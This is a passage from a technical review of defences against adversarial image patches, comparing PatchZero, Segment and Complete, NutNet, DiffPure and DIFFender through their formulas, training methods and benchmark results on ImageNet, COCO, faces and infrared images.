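where X̄ is the mean pixel value of the dataset. Here M is 1 on clean pixels and 0 on the patch, the reverse of the mask in the general purifier formula. The mean is a natural choice because image classifiers usually subtract it from their input before doing anything else. A pixel of the mean colour therefore enters the network as zero, which is where the name PatchZero comes from.

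Xu and colleagues train the detector on an equal mix of clean images and images with patches of random size and position. They consider making the patches with either a downstream-only attack, which follows the classifier's gradient and ignores the patch detector, or an adaptive attack, which follows the gradient through both networks. The threshold blocks that gradient, so they use BPDA, which replaces the threshold with a sigmoid when computing the gradient.

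Training on adaptive attacks from the start works badly. Early in training the detector's output is close to random, so the gradient that passes through it points in a misleading direction and the attack produces poor training examples. Xu and colleagues therefore split the training into two stages:

1. Train on downstream-only patches until the detector begins to converge.
2. Switch to adaptive patches, and generate new ones at every training step against the detector's current weights.

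In the second stage, the attacker and defender adapt to each other, and Xu and colleagues point out that this process is not guaranteed to converge. The patches change as the detector improves, becoming more colourful and granular in the classification task. In their experiments, the detector still learned to find the patches.

The table shows top-1 accuracy in percent on ImageNet for a ResNet-50 classifier, with patches covering 2% of the image at random positions. All the attacks are downstream-only. Masked PGD (projected gradient descent) changes the patch's pixels in small steps along the sign of the gradient. Masked AutoPGD adjusts its step size automatically, and masked Carlini-Wagner (CW) tends to produce subtler patterns.

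| Defence | No attack | Masked PGD | Masked AutoPGD | Masked CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.62 | 14.35 | 9.40 | 49.57 |
| PatchGuard | 60.40 | 49.41 | 48.91 | 56.95 |
| PatchCleanser | 80.54 | 64.30 | 63.57 | 73.12 |
| PatchZero | 81.47 | 75.60 | 76.80 | 74.24 |

PatchGuard and PatchCleanser are certified defences, meaning they are proven to resist patches up to a given size. Unlike PatchZero, they need to know that size in advance. PatchZero lowers accuracy on clean images by only 0.15 points, compared with 4.5 for LGS in the LGS paper's own ImageNet test. With a perfect mask, the mean-colour fill would have brought accuracy back almost to the clean level.

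Of the three attacks, masked CW does the least damage to an undefended classifier but is the hardest for PatchZero to defend against. Xu and colleagues think this is because the other two produce extreme pixel values, which stand out more from a natural photograph. They trained a separate detector on each attack and tested it on all three, and training on subtle patches transferred much better to garish ones than the reverse. A detector trained on masked CW reached 80.72% against masked AutoPGD, while one trained on masked AutoPGD reached only 66.97% against masked CW.

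The same experiment suggests that the second stage of training lowers accuracy against uninformed attackers by about five points. A detector trained only on downstream-only masked PGD patches restored accuracy to 81.07% against that attack, while PatchZero with both stages restored it to 75.60%. The second stage adds resistance to informed attackers, but they still pushed accuracy down to 55.46%.

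PatchZero also restored most of the lost accuracy when patches were larger. On RESISC-45, a collection of aerial photographs in 45 classes, Masked PGD with square patches covering 9% of the image cut accuracy from 92.9% to 3.0%, and PatchZero raised it to 87.5%. Under the same attack, adversarial training reached 71.8% and JPEG compression reached 4.1%. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on clean images by nine points.

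The quality of the masks explains most of this result. Against masked AutoPGD patches on RESISC-45, the detector found 99.8% of the patch pixels, and 99.1% of the pixels it flagged belonged to the patch. On clean images it flagged about five pixels in a million, or one pixel in every three images. ImageNet is harder, probably because its photographs are more varied.

The same pipeline works for other tasks, although each needs its own trained detector. On the Pascal VOC object-detection dataset, a 120 × 120 patch lowered AP@0.5 from 76.4% to 10.9%. PatchZero raised it to 66.1%, compared with 48.1% for JPEG compression. In this test and in the masked AutoPGD attacks on ImageNet, the attacker could change each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the patches were weaker than a freely designed sticker.

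For video, Xu and colleagues reported results only for adaptive attacks. They used 202 clips from the human-action dataset UCF101 and kept the patch in the same place in every frame of a clip. Under masked PGD with patches covering 5% of the frame, accuracy was 8.42% for the undefended classifier and 81.68% with PatchZero. Under masked AutoPGD with patches covering 10%, it was 0.00% and 76.24%. With so few clips, each PatchZero figure has a standard error of about three points, but the gains are far larger.

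Because the detector labels pixels instead of drawing boxes, it can handle patches of unfamiliar shapes. Xu and colleagues trained one version on square patches and tested it on the Dynamic APRICOT dataset, which mixes diamond, octagon and rectangle patches. The patches reduced mean average precision from 27.33% to 0% without a defence, and to 20.67% with PatchZero.

Three kinds of failure remained. A patch whose texture resembled the background could escape detection, the mask missed some pixels at the patch's border, and a patch on top of the main object hid it even when the mask was right. Better training might reduce the first two, but masking cannot recover the part of an object that a patch covers.

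### Segment and Complete: turning a partial mask into a full one

Segment and Complete (SAC), the defence that Liu and colleagues built for object detectors, uses the patch's shape to cover pixels that its segmenter misses. If the defender knows that patches are square, a ragged, incomplete mask can be enough to locate the whole square. SAC runs a trained segmenter, completes its output into squares, blacks them out and passes the image to the detector.

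The segmenter is a U-Net, a network that shrinks the image to gather context and then enlarges it again to label each pixel. Liu and colleagues first trained it on 50,000 images with 100 × 100 patches that they had optimised against an object detector. They then used what they call self-adversarial training. For a patch P at location l on image x, with true mask M, they look for the patch that confuses the segmenter most:

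P̂ = argmax over P of L(S(A(x, l, P)), M)

Here S is the segmenter, A pastes the patch into the image, and L is the binary cross-entropy, a loss that grows as the predicted probabilities move away from the true mask. The segmenter trains on a weighted mix of clean images (weight 0.3) and images with these worst-case patches (weight 0.7).

PatchZero's second stage attacks the patch detector and the downstream model together. SAC's second stage attacks only the segmenter, so it needs neither the object detector nor labelled objects, and the trained segmenter can protect other detectors. Liu and colleagues moved the segmenter from Faster R-CNN, which proposes regions and then classifies them, to SSD, a faster single-pass detector, without retraining. SAC's worst-case patches don't have to fool any detector, so they model real attacks imperfectly, but training on them teaches the segmenter to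 find anything that looks like a patch.

The completion step measures errors by the Hamming distance d_H, the number of pixels on which two masks disagree. Suppose the patch is a square of side s, and let M̂ be the segmenter's mask. SAC goes through every s × s square in the image and keeps each square Q for which

d_H(M̂, Q) / s² ≤ γ

where γ is a tolerance between 0 and 1. The final mask is the union of all the squares it keeps. The guarantee follows directly. If the segmenter's mask is within γ · s² pixels of the true patch, the true patch is one of the squares that pass the test, so the union covers all of it.

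For example, if the segmenter flags only the first three columns of a 4 × 4 patch, it has flagged 12 of the 16 pixels. The distance to any candidate square is then 16 + 12 − 2n, where n is the number of flagged pixels inside the square.

| Candidate square | Flagged pixels inside | Distance | Distance / 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True position | 12 | 4 | 0.25 |
| One column to the left | 12 | 4 | 0.25 |
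| One row up | 9 | 10 | 0.63 |
| One column to the right | 8 | 12 | 0.75 |

With γ = 0.37, SAC keeps the true square and the one to its left, since the flagged pixels fit both equally well. Their union is 4 rows by 5 columns, so SAC erases the whole patch and 4 clean pixels. With γ = 0.1, it would keep no squares. With γ = 0.69, it would also keep the squares one row up and one row down, making the mask 30 pixels, almost twice the size of the patch.

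As the example suggests, the method is sensitive to γ, so SAC starts with a low value and raises it until some square passes. On attempt t, γ = 1 − 0.9 · 0.7^(t−1), which gives 0.10, 0.37, 0.56, 0.69 and so on. If no square passes after 15 attempts, SAC treats the image as having no patch.

The guarantee holds only for the value of γ at which the search stops, so the mask can miss much of the patch if the search stops too early. Suppose the patch measures 100 × 100 and an attacker induces the segmenter to flag only a 50 × 50 square inside it. A candidate of side 50 then matches perfectly, so the search stops at γ = 0.10 with a mask slightly larger than 50 × 50. The true patch is at a relative distance of 0.75 and never enters the union, which leaves more than two thirds of the attacker's pixels exposed. Liu and colleagues found that attacks on the full defence produced patches with more structured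 noise, which they interpret as attempts to fool the completion step, but SAC lost only one to two points of precision on COCO to the strongest adaptive attack they devised.

The guarantee also requires the patch to be an upright square of an expected size. Liu and colleagues allowed sides of 25, 50, 75, 100 and, on one dataset, 125 pixels. For unknown shapes, they erase everything that either the segmenter or the completion step marks. SAC then did well against circles, rectangles and ellipses, although the mask could be larger than the patch.

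Several patches cause a different problem, because flagged pixels outside a candidate square count as errors. If the segmenter perfectly finds two separate 100 × 100 patches, the distance from either square to the mask is 10,000 pixels, the area of the other patch, which gives a ratio of 1. No value of γ in the search reaches 1, so by the formula the completion step returns nothing and the defence has to rely on the segmenter's own mask. Liu and colleagues used one patch per image throughout.

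The main tests used 1,000 images each from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and xView, a collection of overhead images. The table gives mean AP@0.5 over all object classes, in percent, against attacks designed without taking the defence into account.

| Dataset and patch | No defence | Adversarial training | LGS | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, no patch | 49.0 | 40.2 | 42.7 | 49.0 |
| COCO, 75 × 75 | 19.8 | 23.5 | 36.8 | 45.7 |
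| COCO, 100 × 100 | 14.4 | 18.6 | 35.2 | 45.0 |
| COCO, 125 × 125 | 9.9 | 13.9 | 32.8 | 40.7 |
| xView, no patch | 27.2 | 22.2 | 19.1 | 27.2 |
| xView, 50 × 50 | 8.4 | 12.1 | 11.9 | 25.3 |
| xView, 75 × 75 | 7.1 | 8.6 | 10.9 | 23.6 |
| xView, 100 × 100 | 5.3 | 7.2 | 9.8 | 23.2 |

SAC did not measurably lower precision on clean images, and it recovered most of the precision lost to attacks on both datasets. Its advantage over LGS was larger on xView, where LGS lowered precision by eight points even without an attack. Overhead images are full of small, sharp objects, which LGS tends to darken. Adversarial training might have done better with more than ten epochs, the most Liu and colleagues could run.

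On COCO, the detector sometimes mistook the blacked-out area for a television, a traffic light or a suitcase, which are also dark and rectangular. Liu and colleagues suggest fine-tuning the detector on images with black blocks at random positions. That would probably work, but the operator would then have to retrain the downstream model.

Segment and Complete tests its defence, SAC, against printed patches using APRICOT, a public set of 1,011 photographs of 60 patches in real scenes. APRICOT marks each patch only with a rough box, so the paper adds hand-drawn pixel masks, released as APRICOT-Mask. The segmenter was trained on photographs of 54 of the patches and tested on the other six, which appear in 138 photographs. An attack counted as successful if the detector reported the attacker's chosen object at the patch's position. SAC cut the success rate from 7.97% to 2.17%.

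Those percentages correspond to 11 and 3 photographs. The patches had been made for other detectors and mostly failed on this one even without a defence, so the test provides little evidence about patches designed for this detector.

### NutNet: a generative model that locates but does not repaint

PatchZero and SAC both learn what patches look like from examples, so they may miss new kinds of patch. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this problem in *I Don't Know You, But I Can Catch You* by training on clean images and random noise, with no adversarial patches. Their defence, NutNet, is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. If it can reconstruct only ordinary image content, a large reconstruction error indicates something foreign.

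NutNet splits a 416 × 416 image into 1,024 blocks of 13 × 13 pixels, and its autoencoder processes each one separately. A patch that covers only a small part of the image can fill a whole block. Lin and colleagues chose this block size after finding that patches in earlier attacks generally had to be at least about one thirtieth of the image's height to work. Small blocks also allow a small network, with about 5,000 parameters compared with more than a million for the U-Net in SAC.

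Training on clean images alone fails because an autoencoder can learn to copy any input, including a patch. Lin and colleagues therefore add "destructive training". They paste stretched and rescaled blocks of random noise onto clean images and train the network to output noise of mean 0 and variance 1 in response, while still reconstructing the clean images accurately. The pasted noise needn't resemble real patches, because it only has to stop the network from copying its input. Uniform noise worked about as well as Gaussian noise.

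The reconstruction error then decides what to erase, through two masks:

- m₁ is 1 on every pixel of a block whose average error exceeds a threshold κ₁.
- m₂ is 1 on every single pixel whose error exceeds a threshold κ₂.

NutNet erases the pixels where both masks are 1 and fills them with grey. Suppose the block threshold κ₁ is 0.12 and the pixel threshold κ₂ is 0.2, which are within the range that Lin and colleagues tested. If a patch covers half a block, with an error of 0.30 on its pixels and 0.03 on the clean ones, the block's average error is 0.165. That exceeds κ₁, but only the patch pixels exceed κ₂, so only they turn grey. In a clean block with a cable against the sky, 30 of the 169 pixels might have an error of 0.25 and the rest 0.02. The cable pixels exceed κ₂, but the block's average is 0.06, which is below κ₁, so NutNet leaves them unchanged.

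NutNet works best with both its block mask and its pixel mask. In a test with the YOLOv3 detector, a patch meant to hide people cut AP@0.5 for the person class from 0.961 to 0.206. NutNet raised it to 0.837 with both masks, 0.763 with the block mask alone and 0.687 with the pixel mask alone. Either mask alone erases too much of the surrounding image, and each also did worse than the combination on clean images.

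NutNet is a generative model used only for measurement. Its reconstruction never reaches the detector and would be useless as a fill, because destructive training is meant to make the output for a patch noise.

The right thresholds depend on the attack. A hiding attack makes a real object disappear, while an appearing attack makes the detector report an object that isn't there. To stop an appearing attack, the defence should erase as much of the patch as possible, but against a hiding attack it also has to spare the person behind the patch. With κ₁ = 0.20, raising κ₂ from 0.1 to 0.3 slightly improved detection of hidden people, from 0.761 to 0.794. But the AP@0.5 for phantom people, which should be near zero, rose from 0.057 to 0.457.

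On average across six detectors, NutNet raised AP@0.5 under hiding attacks from 49.3% to 72.6%, lowered it under appearing attacks from 80.1% to 2.0%, and lost 0.4% on clean images. In videos of printed patches, one well-known hiding patch worked in 83.0% of frames without NutNet and in 0.7% with it. Most of NutNet's failures on the APRICOT photographs occurred in dim light, where the patches were also much less effective.

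Lin and colleagues also compared how much of each patch the defences covered after rotation, scaling and other changes. NutNet covered 97%, SAC 53% and Jedi 39%. This measure ignores clean pixels erased by mistake, so a mask over the entire image would score 100%. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) used a stricter measure, the overlap between the masks and the true patches, and NutNet's result was only average. It still protected detectors best overall among the defences they compared.

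That result is surprising if blanking needs an accurate mask, but another of Lin and colleagues' experiments may explain it. They covered a random share of a hiding patch's pixels and measured YOLOv2's AP@0.5 for people. It was 0.218 with the patch intact, 0.722 with half of its pixels covered and 0.783 with 80% covered. This patch evidently worked as a whole pattern, and breaking it up restored detection almost as well as removing it.

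Xu and colleagues, however, report that leaving even 1% of the patch's pixels uncovered, especially at the border, can affect accuracy. The two findings probably differ because the attacks did. Lin and colleagues used a patch that had to work on many images and after printing, and that had not been optimised to survive partial masking. Xu and colleagues optimised a new patch for each image against the defence itself, so the attack could concentrate on whatever the mask left uncovered. Random gaps are also less dangerous than a continuous strip.

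The best support for blanking comes from a comparison by Lin and colleagues, who put hiding patches of increasing size on people and then replaced them with plain grey squares of the same size. Sizes are the patch's height as a share of the diagonal of the person's box, and scores are AP@0.5 for YOLOv2, which reached 0.847 on clean images.

| Patch size | Patch, no defence | Patch, NutNet | Grey square instead of patch |
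|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.327 | 0.762 | 0.798 |
| 0.25 | 0.136 | 0.721 | 0.751 |
| 0.30 | 0.066 | 0.656 | 0.672 |
| 0.35 | 0.031 | 0.498 | 0.524 |
| 0.40 | 0.023 | 0.344 | 0.334 |

NutNet came within 0.04 of the grey square at every size, so it had removed nearly all the adversarial effect. The remaining loss came from covering part of the person. At size 0.20, a square patch on a person whose box is twice as tall as it is wide covers 10% of the box, and blanking it lowers detection only slightly. At size 0.40 it covers 40%, and even the harmless square leaves the detector at 0.334. A more accurate mask can't recover that loss. Blanking would do even worse against patterns printed over a whole garment, because a correct mask would erase most of the person. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* notes that the defences it reviews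 had been tested only on patches.

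## The case for rebuilding: DIFFender and text-guided diffusion

Researchers who favour rebuilding argue that a patch does harm both by adding misleading pixels and by hiding pixels the model needs. Blanking out the patch, even with a perfect mask, deals only with the first harm because it doesn't restore what the patch covered.

A generator that paints over the patch works from the same pixels outside the mask that blanking leaves for the classifier, so it has no extra evidence about the picture. It can, however, use what it learned in training about how pictures usually continue. If a patch sits in the middle of a fence, a generator trained on a very large collection of photographs will probably continue the fence. The classifier then receives the kind of image it was trained on instead of one with a square hole.

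The best-known defence of this kind is DIFFender, which Kang, Dong and colleagues (2024) presented at a computer-vision conference. The same seven researchers extended it to infrared cameras in a journal version (Wei et al., 2025). The ImageNet results are the same in both.

### Why denoising the whole picture fails

The simplest way to purify an image with a diffusion model needs no mask. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, which adds noise to the image up to a point t*, between 0 and 1, and then removes it. The paper proved two results about t*, the method's main setting.

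The first theorem concerns the gap between clean and attacked images. Let p_t be the distribution of clean images after noise up to time t, and q_t the same for attacked images. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between them, a standard measure of how distinguishable two distributions are, never increases with t. Enough noise therefore removes the effect of any attack. The theorem doesn't limit the size of the perturbation, so it also covers patches.

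The second result shows the cost. With probability at least 1 − δ, the purified image x̂ and the clean image x satisfy

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖ε_a‖ + √(e^(2γ(t*)) − 1) · C_δ + γ(t*) · C_s

where ε_a is the attacker's change, γ(t*) grows with the amount of noise added up to t*, C_δ depends on δ and the number of pixels, and C_s bounds the network's output. The last two terms increase with t*, so more noise allows the result to drift further from the original. Nie and colleagues settled on a small t*, reasoning that adversarial perturbations are usually small and need little noise to remove. *LightPure*, a version of the idea for phones, gives the usual range: according to *LightPure* (2024), noise for 7.5% to 15% of the diffusion steps is enough, depending on the dataset.

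A rough calculation shows that the noise added during purification can be much stronger than a faint attack but weaker than a patch. Diffusion models usually scale pixels to run from −1 to 1, so a faint attack of 0.031 on the 0-to-1 scale becomes 0.063. With a common noise schedule (a noise rate that rises linearly from 0.1 to 20), stopping at t* = 0.15 shrinks the picture to 0.89 of its amplitude and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.46. The faint attack shrinks to 0.056, about an eighth of the noise level. A patch pixel that differs from the original by half the brightness range has a difference of 1 on the new scale, which shrinks to 0.89, about twice the noise level.

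Raising t* until the noise overwhelms the patch also overwhelms the scene, because the light and dark parts of the scene differ by about as much as the patch differs from what it covers. When Wei and colleagues tried four noise ratios, the patch was still there at 0.15 and 0.5, and the structure of the scene broke down at 0.7 and 0.9.

With DiffPure, Inception-v3 was 10.5% accurate against AdvP and 15.2% against LaVAN, while Swin-S was 18.4% accurate against AdvP and 26.2% against LaVAN. DiffPure also lowered accuracy on unattacked images from 100% to 65.2% on Inception-v3 and to 74.6% on Swin-S, even at a setting where most patches still worked.

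Later work on whole-image purification reports the same trade-off between noise and lost content outside the patch setting. *Divide and Conquer* (2025) attributes it to adding equally strong noise to every region of the image, and *NADD* (2026) still describes it as the limit on existing purifiers against stronger attacks. Patches are an extreme case because the whole attack sits in one region. A purifier given that region's location could apply unlimited noise there and leave the rest of the image alone.

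### Denoised copies disagree inside the patch

The failed experiment also suggested a way to find the patch. At a noise ratio of about 0.5, denoising preserved the scene but neither removed the patch nor made it look natural. Wei and colleagues denoised the same attacked image several times and compared the results. Their difference maps for ImageNet photographs show that the copies agreed over most of the scene but differed sharply inside the patch. The researchers call this effect Adversarial Anomaly Perception.

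DIFFender offers its explanation as a conjecture. A diffusion model learns what natural images look like. An optimised patch is far more complex than the noise in real photographs, and a real sticker may sit where no such object belongs, so the model has trouble fitting either into what it has learned. The denoiser can be pictured as filling in whatever the noise has hidden. Given any two noisy copies of a stretch of road, it restores much the same road in both. It has little to go on when it restores a patch, so the result may depend on the particular noise added.

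The conjecture combines two ideas that make different predictions. If complexity causes the disagreement, a plain or cartoon sticker should go undetected, but if the model reacts to things that are out of place, even a simple sticker should be detected. The sticker results on ImageNet and on faces give conflicting evidence on this.

Like Jedi and NutNet, DIFFender looks for whatever is unnatural in an image, but it uses a general image generator, which can produce a mask without first being trained as a patch detector.

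### From disagreement to a mask and a repair

DIFFender runs on Stable Diffusion, a text-guided diffusion model, meaning that a written prompt steers what it draws. The model works on a compressed version of the image, called the latent, in which each cell stands for a block of 8 × 8 pixels. The defence has five steps:

1. Add noise to the attacked image up to a ratio of 0.5.
2. Make two one-step estimates of the clean image, one guided by a localization prompt such as "adversarial" and one by an empty prompt.
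3. Take the absolute difference between the two latents in every cell, add it up over the channels, and average over three repetitions.
4. Turn the averaged map into a binary mask with a threshold θ, then smooth the mask with a Gaussian filter and widen it by dilation.
5. Give the image and the mask to Stable Diffusion's inpainting model, which repaints the masked region under a second prompt, such as "clean".

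The mask before refinement is

M̂ = Binarize( (1/m) · Σᵢ |x_aⁱ − x_bⁱ| ), with m = 3

where x_aⁱ is the prompted estimate in repetition i and x_bⁱ the unprompted one. One-step estimates are blurry, but the blur matters little here because only the difference between them counts, and Wei and colleagues found that the disagreement over the patch survives. They save a factor of T in run time, where T is the number of steps in full sampling.

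Averaging protects against chance differences. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a patch cell's scaled differences over the three repetitions are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8. Their mean is 0.8, so the cell joins the mask. A clean cell might score 0.6, 0.1 and 0.2. The first repetition alone would have put it in the mask, but its mean is 0.3, so it is left out.

Image editing uses nearly the same method. *DiffEdit* (Couairon et al., 2023) finds the part of a picture to edit by comparing a diffusion model's predictions under different text prompts. To turn a dog into a cat, it edits the area where the predictions for "dog" and "cat" differ. According to *Optimisation-Based Multi-Modal Semantic Image Editing* (2023), it also averages over several random seeds and applies a threshold. Unlike an editor, who knows both descriptions, a defender doesn't know what the patch shows, so DIFFender's prompt can only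 describe an attack in general terms.

The refinement in step 4 extends the mask slightly past the patch. Latent cells are coarse, so an unwidened mask could easily leave a strip of the attacker's pixels along the border, which would influence both the repainting and the classifier. The wider mask also covers some clean content around the patch, which the generator has to redraw.

Step 5 runs the full denoising sequence, because a one-step estimate would be too blurry to use as content. It takes up most of the run time, and Wei and colleagues suggest running it only on images where the first four steps find a patch. They argue that repainting can restore meaning lost when a patch covers an important part of the object, and that the randomness of a long sequence makes the defence harder to attack. When they set the masked region to zero instead of repainting it, accuracy fell by a few points.

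### Tuning the prompts on eight images

Wei and colleagues found that masks drawn with hand-written prompts, which use words such as "adversarial", were sometimes slightly off, so they replaced the words with adjustable vectors. A text-guided model converts each word into a vector, but it also accepts vectors that correspond to no word. DIFFender uses 16 adjustable vectors for the localization prompt and 16 for the repainting prompt. Each vector contains 768 numbers, so there are about 25,000 values to tune, while the hundreds of millions of weights in the diffusion model stay fixed.

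Tuning takes eight attacked images from a single attack, AdvP. By comparison, Liu and colleagues made 50,000 patched images to train the segmenter in SAC. The tuning minimises the sum of three losses:

- The mask loss −Σᵢ Mᵢ · log M̂ᵢ compares the estimated mask M̂ with the true mask M.
- The pixel loss |x_r − x| compares the repaired image x_r with the clean image x.
- The feature loss compares the two images inside a pretrained network, layer by layer, much as Chen and Wei's training loss does.

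As printed, the mask loss penalises only missed patch pixels. A patch pixel adds 0.11 to the loss if its estimate is 0.9, and 2.30 if its estimate is 0.1. A clean pixel has Mᵢ = 0 and adds nothing whatever its estimate, so a mask over the entire image would minimise this loss. Only the other two losses discourage such a mask, because repainting more of the image makes the result match the clean image less closely.

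The ablations, in which Wei and colleagues removed one part at a time, fit this reading. The table gives Inception-v3's accuracy in percent.

| Version of DIFFender | No attack | AdvP | LaVAN | GDPA | RHDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty prompts, no tuning | 89.1 | 76.4 | 66.8 | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| "adversarial" and "clean", no tuning | 87.3 | 77.9 | 68.2 | 70.3 | 47.8 |
| Tuned without the mask loss | 91.8 | 76.2 | 66.0 | 72.3 | 49.2 |
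| Tuned without the pixel loss | 88.3 | 87.1 | 69.5 | 73.8 | 52.7 |
| Tuned without the feature loss | 90.2 | 87.1 | 69.1 | 73.0 | 52.0 |
| Tuned with all three | 91.4 | 88.3 | 71.9 | 75.0 | 53.5 |

Without the mask loss, clean accuracy is slightly higher, but accuracy against AdvP drops by twelve points, to the level of the untuned version. Tuning therefore improves accuracy against AdvP mostly by producing better masks. Without the pixel loss, clean accuracy falls by three points, as expected if nothing keeps the mask from spreading. The feature loss adds one to three points, which is hard to distinguish from chance on 512 images.

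Replacing empty prompts with the hand-written words "adversarial" and "clean" changes accuracy surprisingly little, by less than two points in either direction. With an empty localization prompt, both estimates in step 2 have the same guidance, and presumably only the random noise makes them differ. The defence still raises accuracy against AdvP from 0% to 76.4%. The signal seems to come mostly from the model's unstable handling of the patch rather than from any understanding of the word "adversarial".

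Prompt tuning has a smaller effect on Swin-S. It raises accuracy against AdvP from 89.8% with empty prompts to 94.5%, and accuracy against LaVAN from 81.4% to 85.9%.

### Results on ImageNet

The main test uses 512 correctly classified images and 5% patches. The AdvP and LaVAN attacks are adaptive, although they run for only 100 steps with approximate gradients. GDPA and RHDE are not adaptive. These are the accuracies in percent for Inception-v3:

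| Defence | No attack | AdvP | LaVAN | GDPA | RHDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 0.0 | 8.2 | 64.8 | 39.8 |
| DiffPure | 65.2 | 10.5 | 15.2 | 67.6 | 44.9 |
| LGS | 87.9 | 55.5 | 50.4 | 67.2 | 49.6 |
| Jedi | 92.2 | 67.6 | 20.3 | 74.6 | 47.7 |
| SAC | 92.8 | 84.2 | 65.2 | 68.0 | 41.0 |
| DIFFender | 91.4 | 88.3 | 71.9 | 75.0 | 53.5 |

And for Swin-S:

| Defence | No attack | AdvP | LaVAN | GDPA | RHDE |
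|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 1.6 | 3.5 | 78.1 | 51.6 |
| DiffPure | 74.6 | 18.4 | 26.2 | 77.7 | 62.3 |
| LGS | 89.8 | 65.6 | 59.8 | 82.0 | 69.1 |
| Jedi | 93.4 | 89.1 | 12.1 | 78.1 | 67.6 |
| SAC | 93.6 | 92.8 | 84.6 | 79.3 | 54.9 |
| DIFFender | 93.8 | 94.5 | 85.9 | 82.4 | 70.3 |

DIFFender has the highest accuracy in every attacked column. On Swin-S, it is as accurate against AdvP as on clean images, so nearly all of its remaining errors there are side effects of the defence. It also does well against LaVAN, which was not used to tune it. Jedi's accuracy collapses under LaVAN on both classifiers, and Wei and colleagues suspect that its autoencoder overfitted to one style of mask.

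DIFFender's lead over SAC, which blanks the patch, depends on the classifier. On Inception-v3 it is 4.1 points against AdvP and 6.7 against LaVAN, though SAC lost slightly less accuracy on clean images. On Swin-S the leads are 1.7 and 1.3 points, well within chance for 512 images. On these figures, someone defending a transformer classifier against only optimised patches would have little reason to prefer either method.

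DIFFender was much less effective against RHDE, the attack that uses real stickers. It raised accuracy from 39.8% to 53.5% on Inception-v3 and from 51.6% to 70.3% on Swin-S. That recovered about a quarter of the lost accuracy on Inception-v3 and two fifths on Swin-S, compared with about nine tenths against AdvP. On Swin-S, LGS came within 1.2 points of DIFFender, though it takes only a few lines of arithmetic.

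Wei and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the stickers' irregular shapes and natural appearance, and note that DIFFender was not tuned on any stickers. They suggest that tuning on a few would improve the result. That is plausible, since Chen and Wei's network did far better on real stickers after training that included them, though on traffic signs and not on ImageNet. The results on these images, at least, give little support to the idea that the model can detect whatever is out of place.

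Accuracy also depends on how much of the image the patch hides. Wei and colleagues varied the size of AdvP patches on Inception-v3, using prompts they had tuned only on 5% patches.

| Patch size | No defence | Jedi | SAC | DIFFender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 64.3 | 61.7 | 81.8 | 86.1 |
| 1% | 50.8 | 56.4 | 83.8 | 87.3 |
| 5% | 0.0 | 67.6 | 84.2 | 88.3 |
| 10% | 0.0 | 42.2 | 60.9 | 70.5 |
| 15% | 0.0 | 33.8 | 34.8 | 56.6 |

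DIFFender leads SAC by about four points at patch sizes up to 5% and by 22 points at 15%. This fits the case for rebuilding, because a larger patch hides more of the object and leaves more for the generator to restore. However, the two defences also draw different masks, and part of the gap at 15% may come from SAC's failure to find or complete such large patches. Even with repainting, the classifier mislabels more than 40% of images at that size.

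### Faces

The poor result of *Jujutsu* on faces suggests that face recognition should be a hard case for rebuilding. Wei and colleagues tested DIFFender on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard collection of face photographs, with the FaceNet recognition model. They reused the prompts tuned on ImageNet unchanged.

| Defence | No attack | GDPA | RHDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 56.3 | 42.8 |
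| JPEG compression | 44.1 | 16.8 | 17.8 |
| LGS | 60.9 | 71.9 | 53.5 |
| Jedi | 100.0 | 74.2 | 43.9 |
| SAC | 100.0 | 77.3 | 43.2 |
| DIFFender, empty prompts | 100.0 | 79.3 | 57.2 |
| DIFFender, tuned | 100.0 | 81.1 | 60.7 |

Defences that alter the whole picture do badly on face recognition. JPEG compression alone cuts accuracy on clean faces to 44.1%, while DIFFender misclassified no clean faces. Wei and colleagues suggest that face recognition relies on small local features, which processing the whole picture destroys.

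The RHDE results are more favourable to DIFFender than the ImageNet results. SAC and Jedi barely changed accuracy compared with no defence, so they probably missed most of the stickers, whereas DIFFender gained 14 points with empty prompts and 18 with tuned ones. A cartoon sticker on a face isn't unusually complex, but it is plainly out of place, and faces vary much less than ImageNet scenes. That would explain why what the diffusion model has learned about natural images helps here and fails more often on ImageNet. This is only a guess, because Wei and colleagues don't report how accurate the masks were in these tests.

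DIFFender reaches 60.7% accuracy against stickers on faces, so the attack still succeeds in about four cases out of ten. A successful repair also doesn't have to match the real face closely, because a sticker on a cheek or forehead hides little that identifies a person, and the model may recognise the face from what remains.

### Infrared cameras

Detectors find pedestrians at night using images from infrared cameras, which record heat. An attacker can wear pieces of insulating material that block body heat and show up as dark shapes. Wei and colleagues believe DIFFender is the first defence built for both these patches and ordinary ones.

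The original version of DIFFender failed on infrared images. Even with no attack, it caused the detector YOLOv3 to miss 54 of 128 pedestrians (42.2%). Infrared images make up only a small part of Stable Diffusion's training data, so the model misidentified normal infrared content as anomalous, painted visible-light content over it, or both.

The repair has two parts. The first is an infrared token, a single vector of 768 numbers that stands for the infrared style in the way a word would. To find it, Wei and colleagues took ten infrared images, paired them with template sentences such as "a picture in the style of" the token, and froze the diffusion model. They then searched for the vector v that minimises the model's ordinary training loss:

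E_infrared = argmin over v of E[ ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c(y))‖² ]

Here z_t is the noisy latent, ε the noise in it, ε_θ the network's prediction, and c(y) the encoded sentence, which contains v. The best vector is the one that most helps the model remove noise from infrared images. DIFFender adds this vector to both prompts and keeps it fixed while tuning the rest on eight attacked images. Without the token, the defence returns to its visible-light form.

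The second part consists of two extra losses for the tuning. The temperature loss rests on the observation that insulating patches make the heat pattern uneven. It combines two terms, with weights 0.4 and 0.6:

- The average local standard deviation of the repaired image, which is 0 where neighbouring pixels have equal temperatures.
- The structural similarity between the repaired image and the clean one.

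As printed, the second term adds the similarity itself, so minimising it would make the repair less like the original. The training presumably uses the negative of the similarity or subtracts it from 1.

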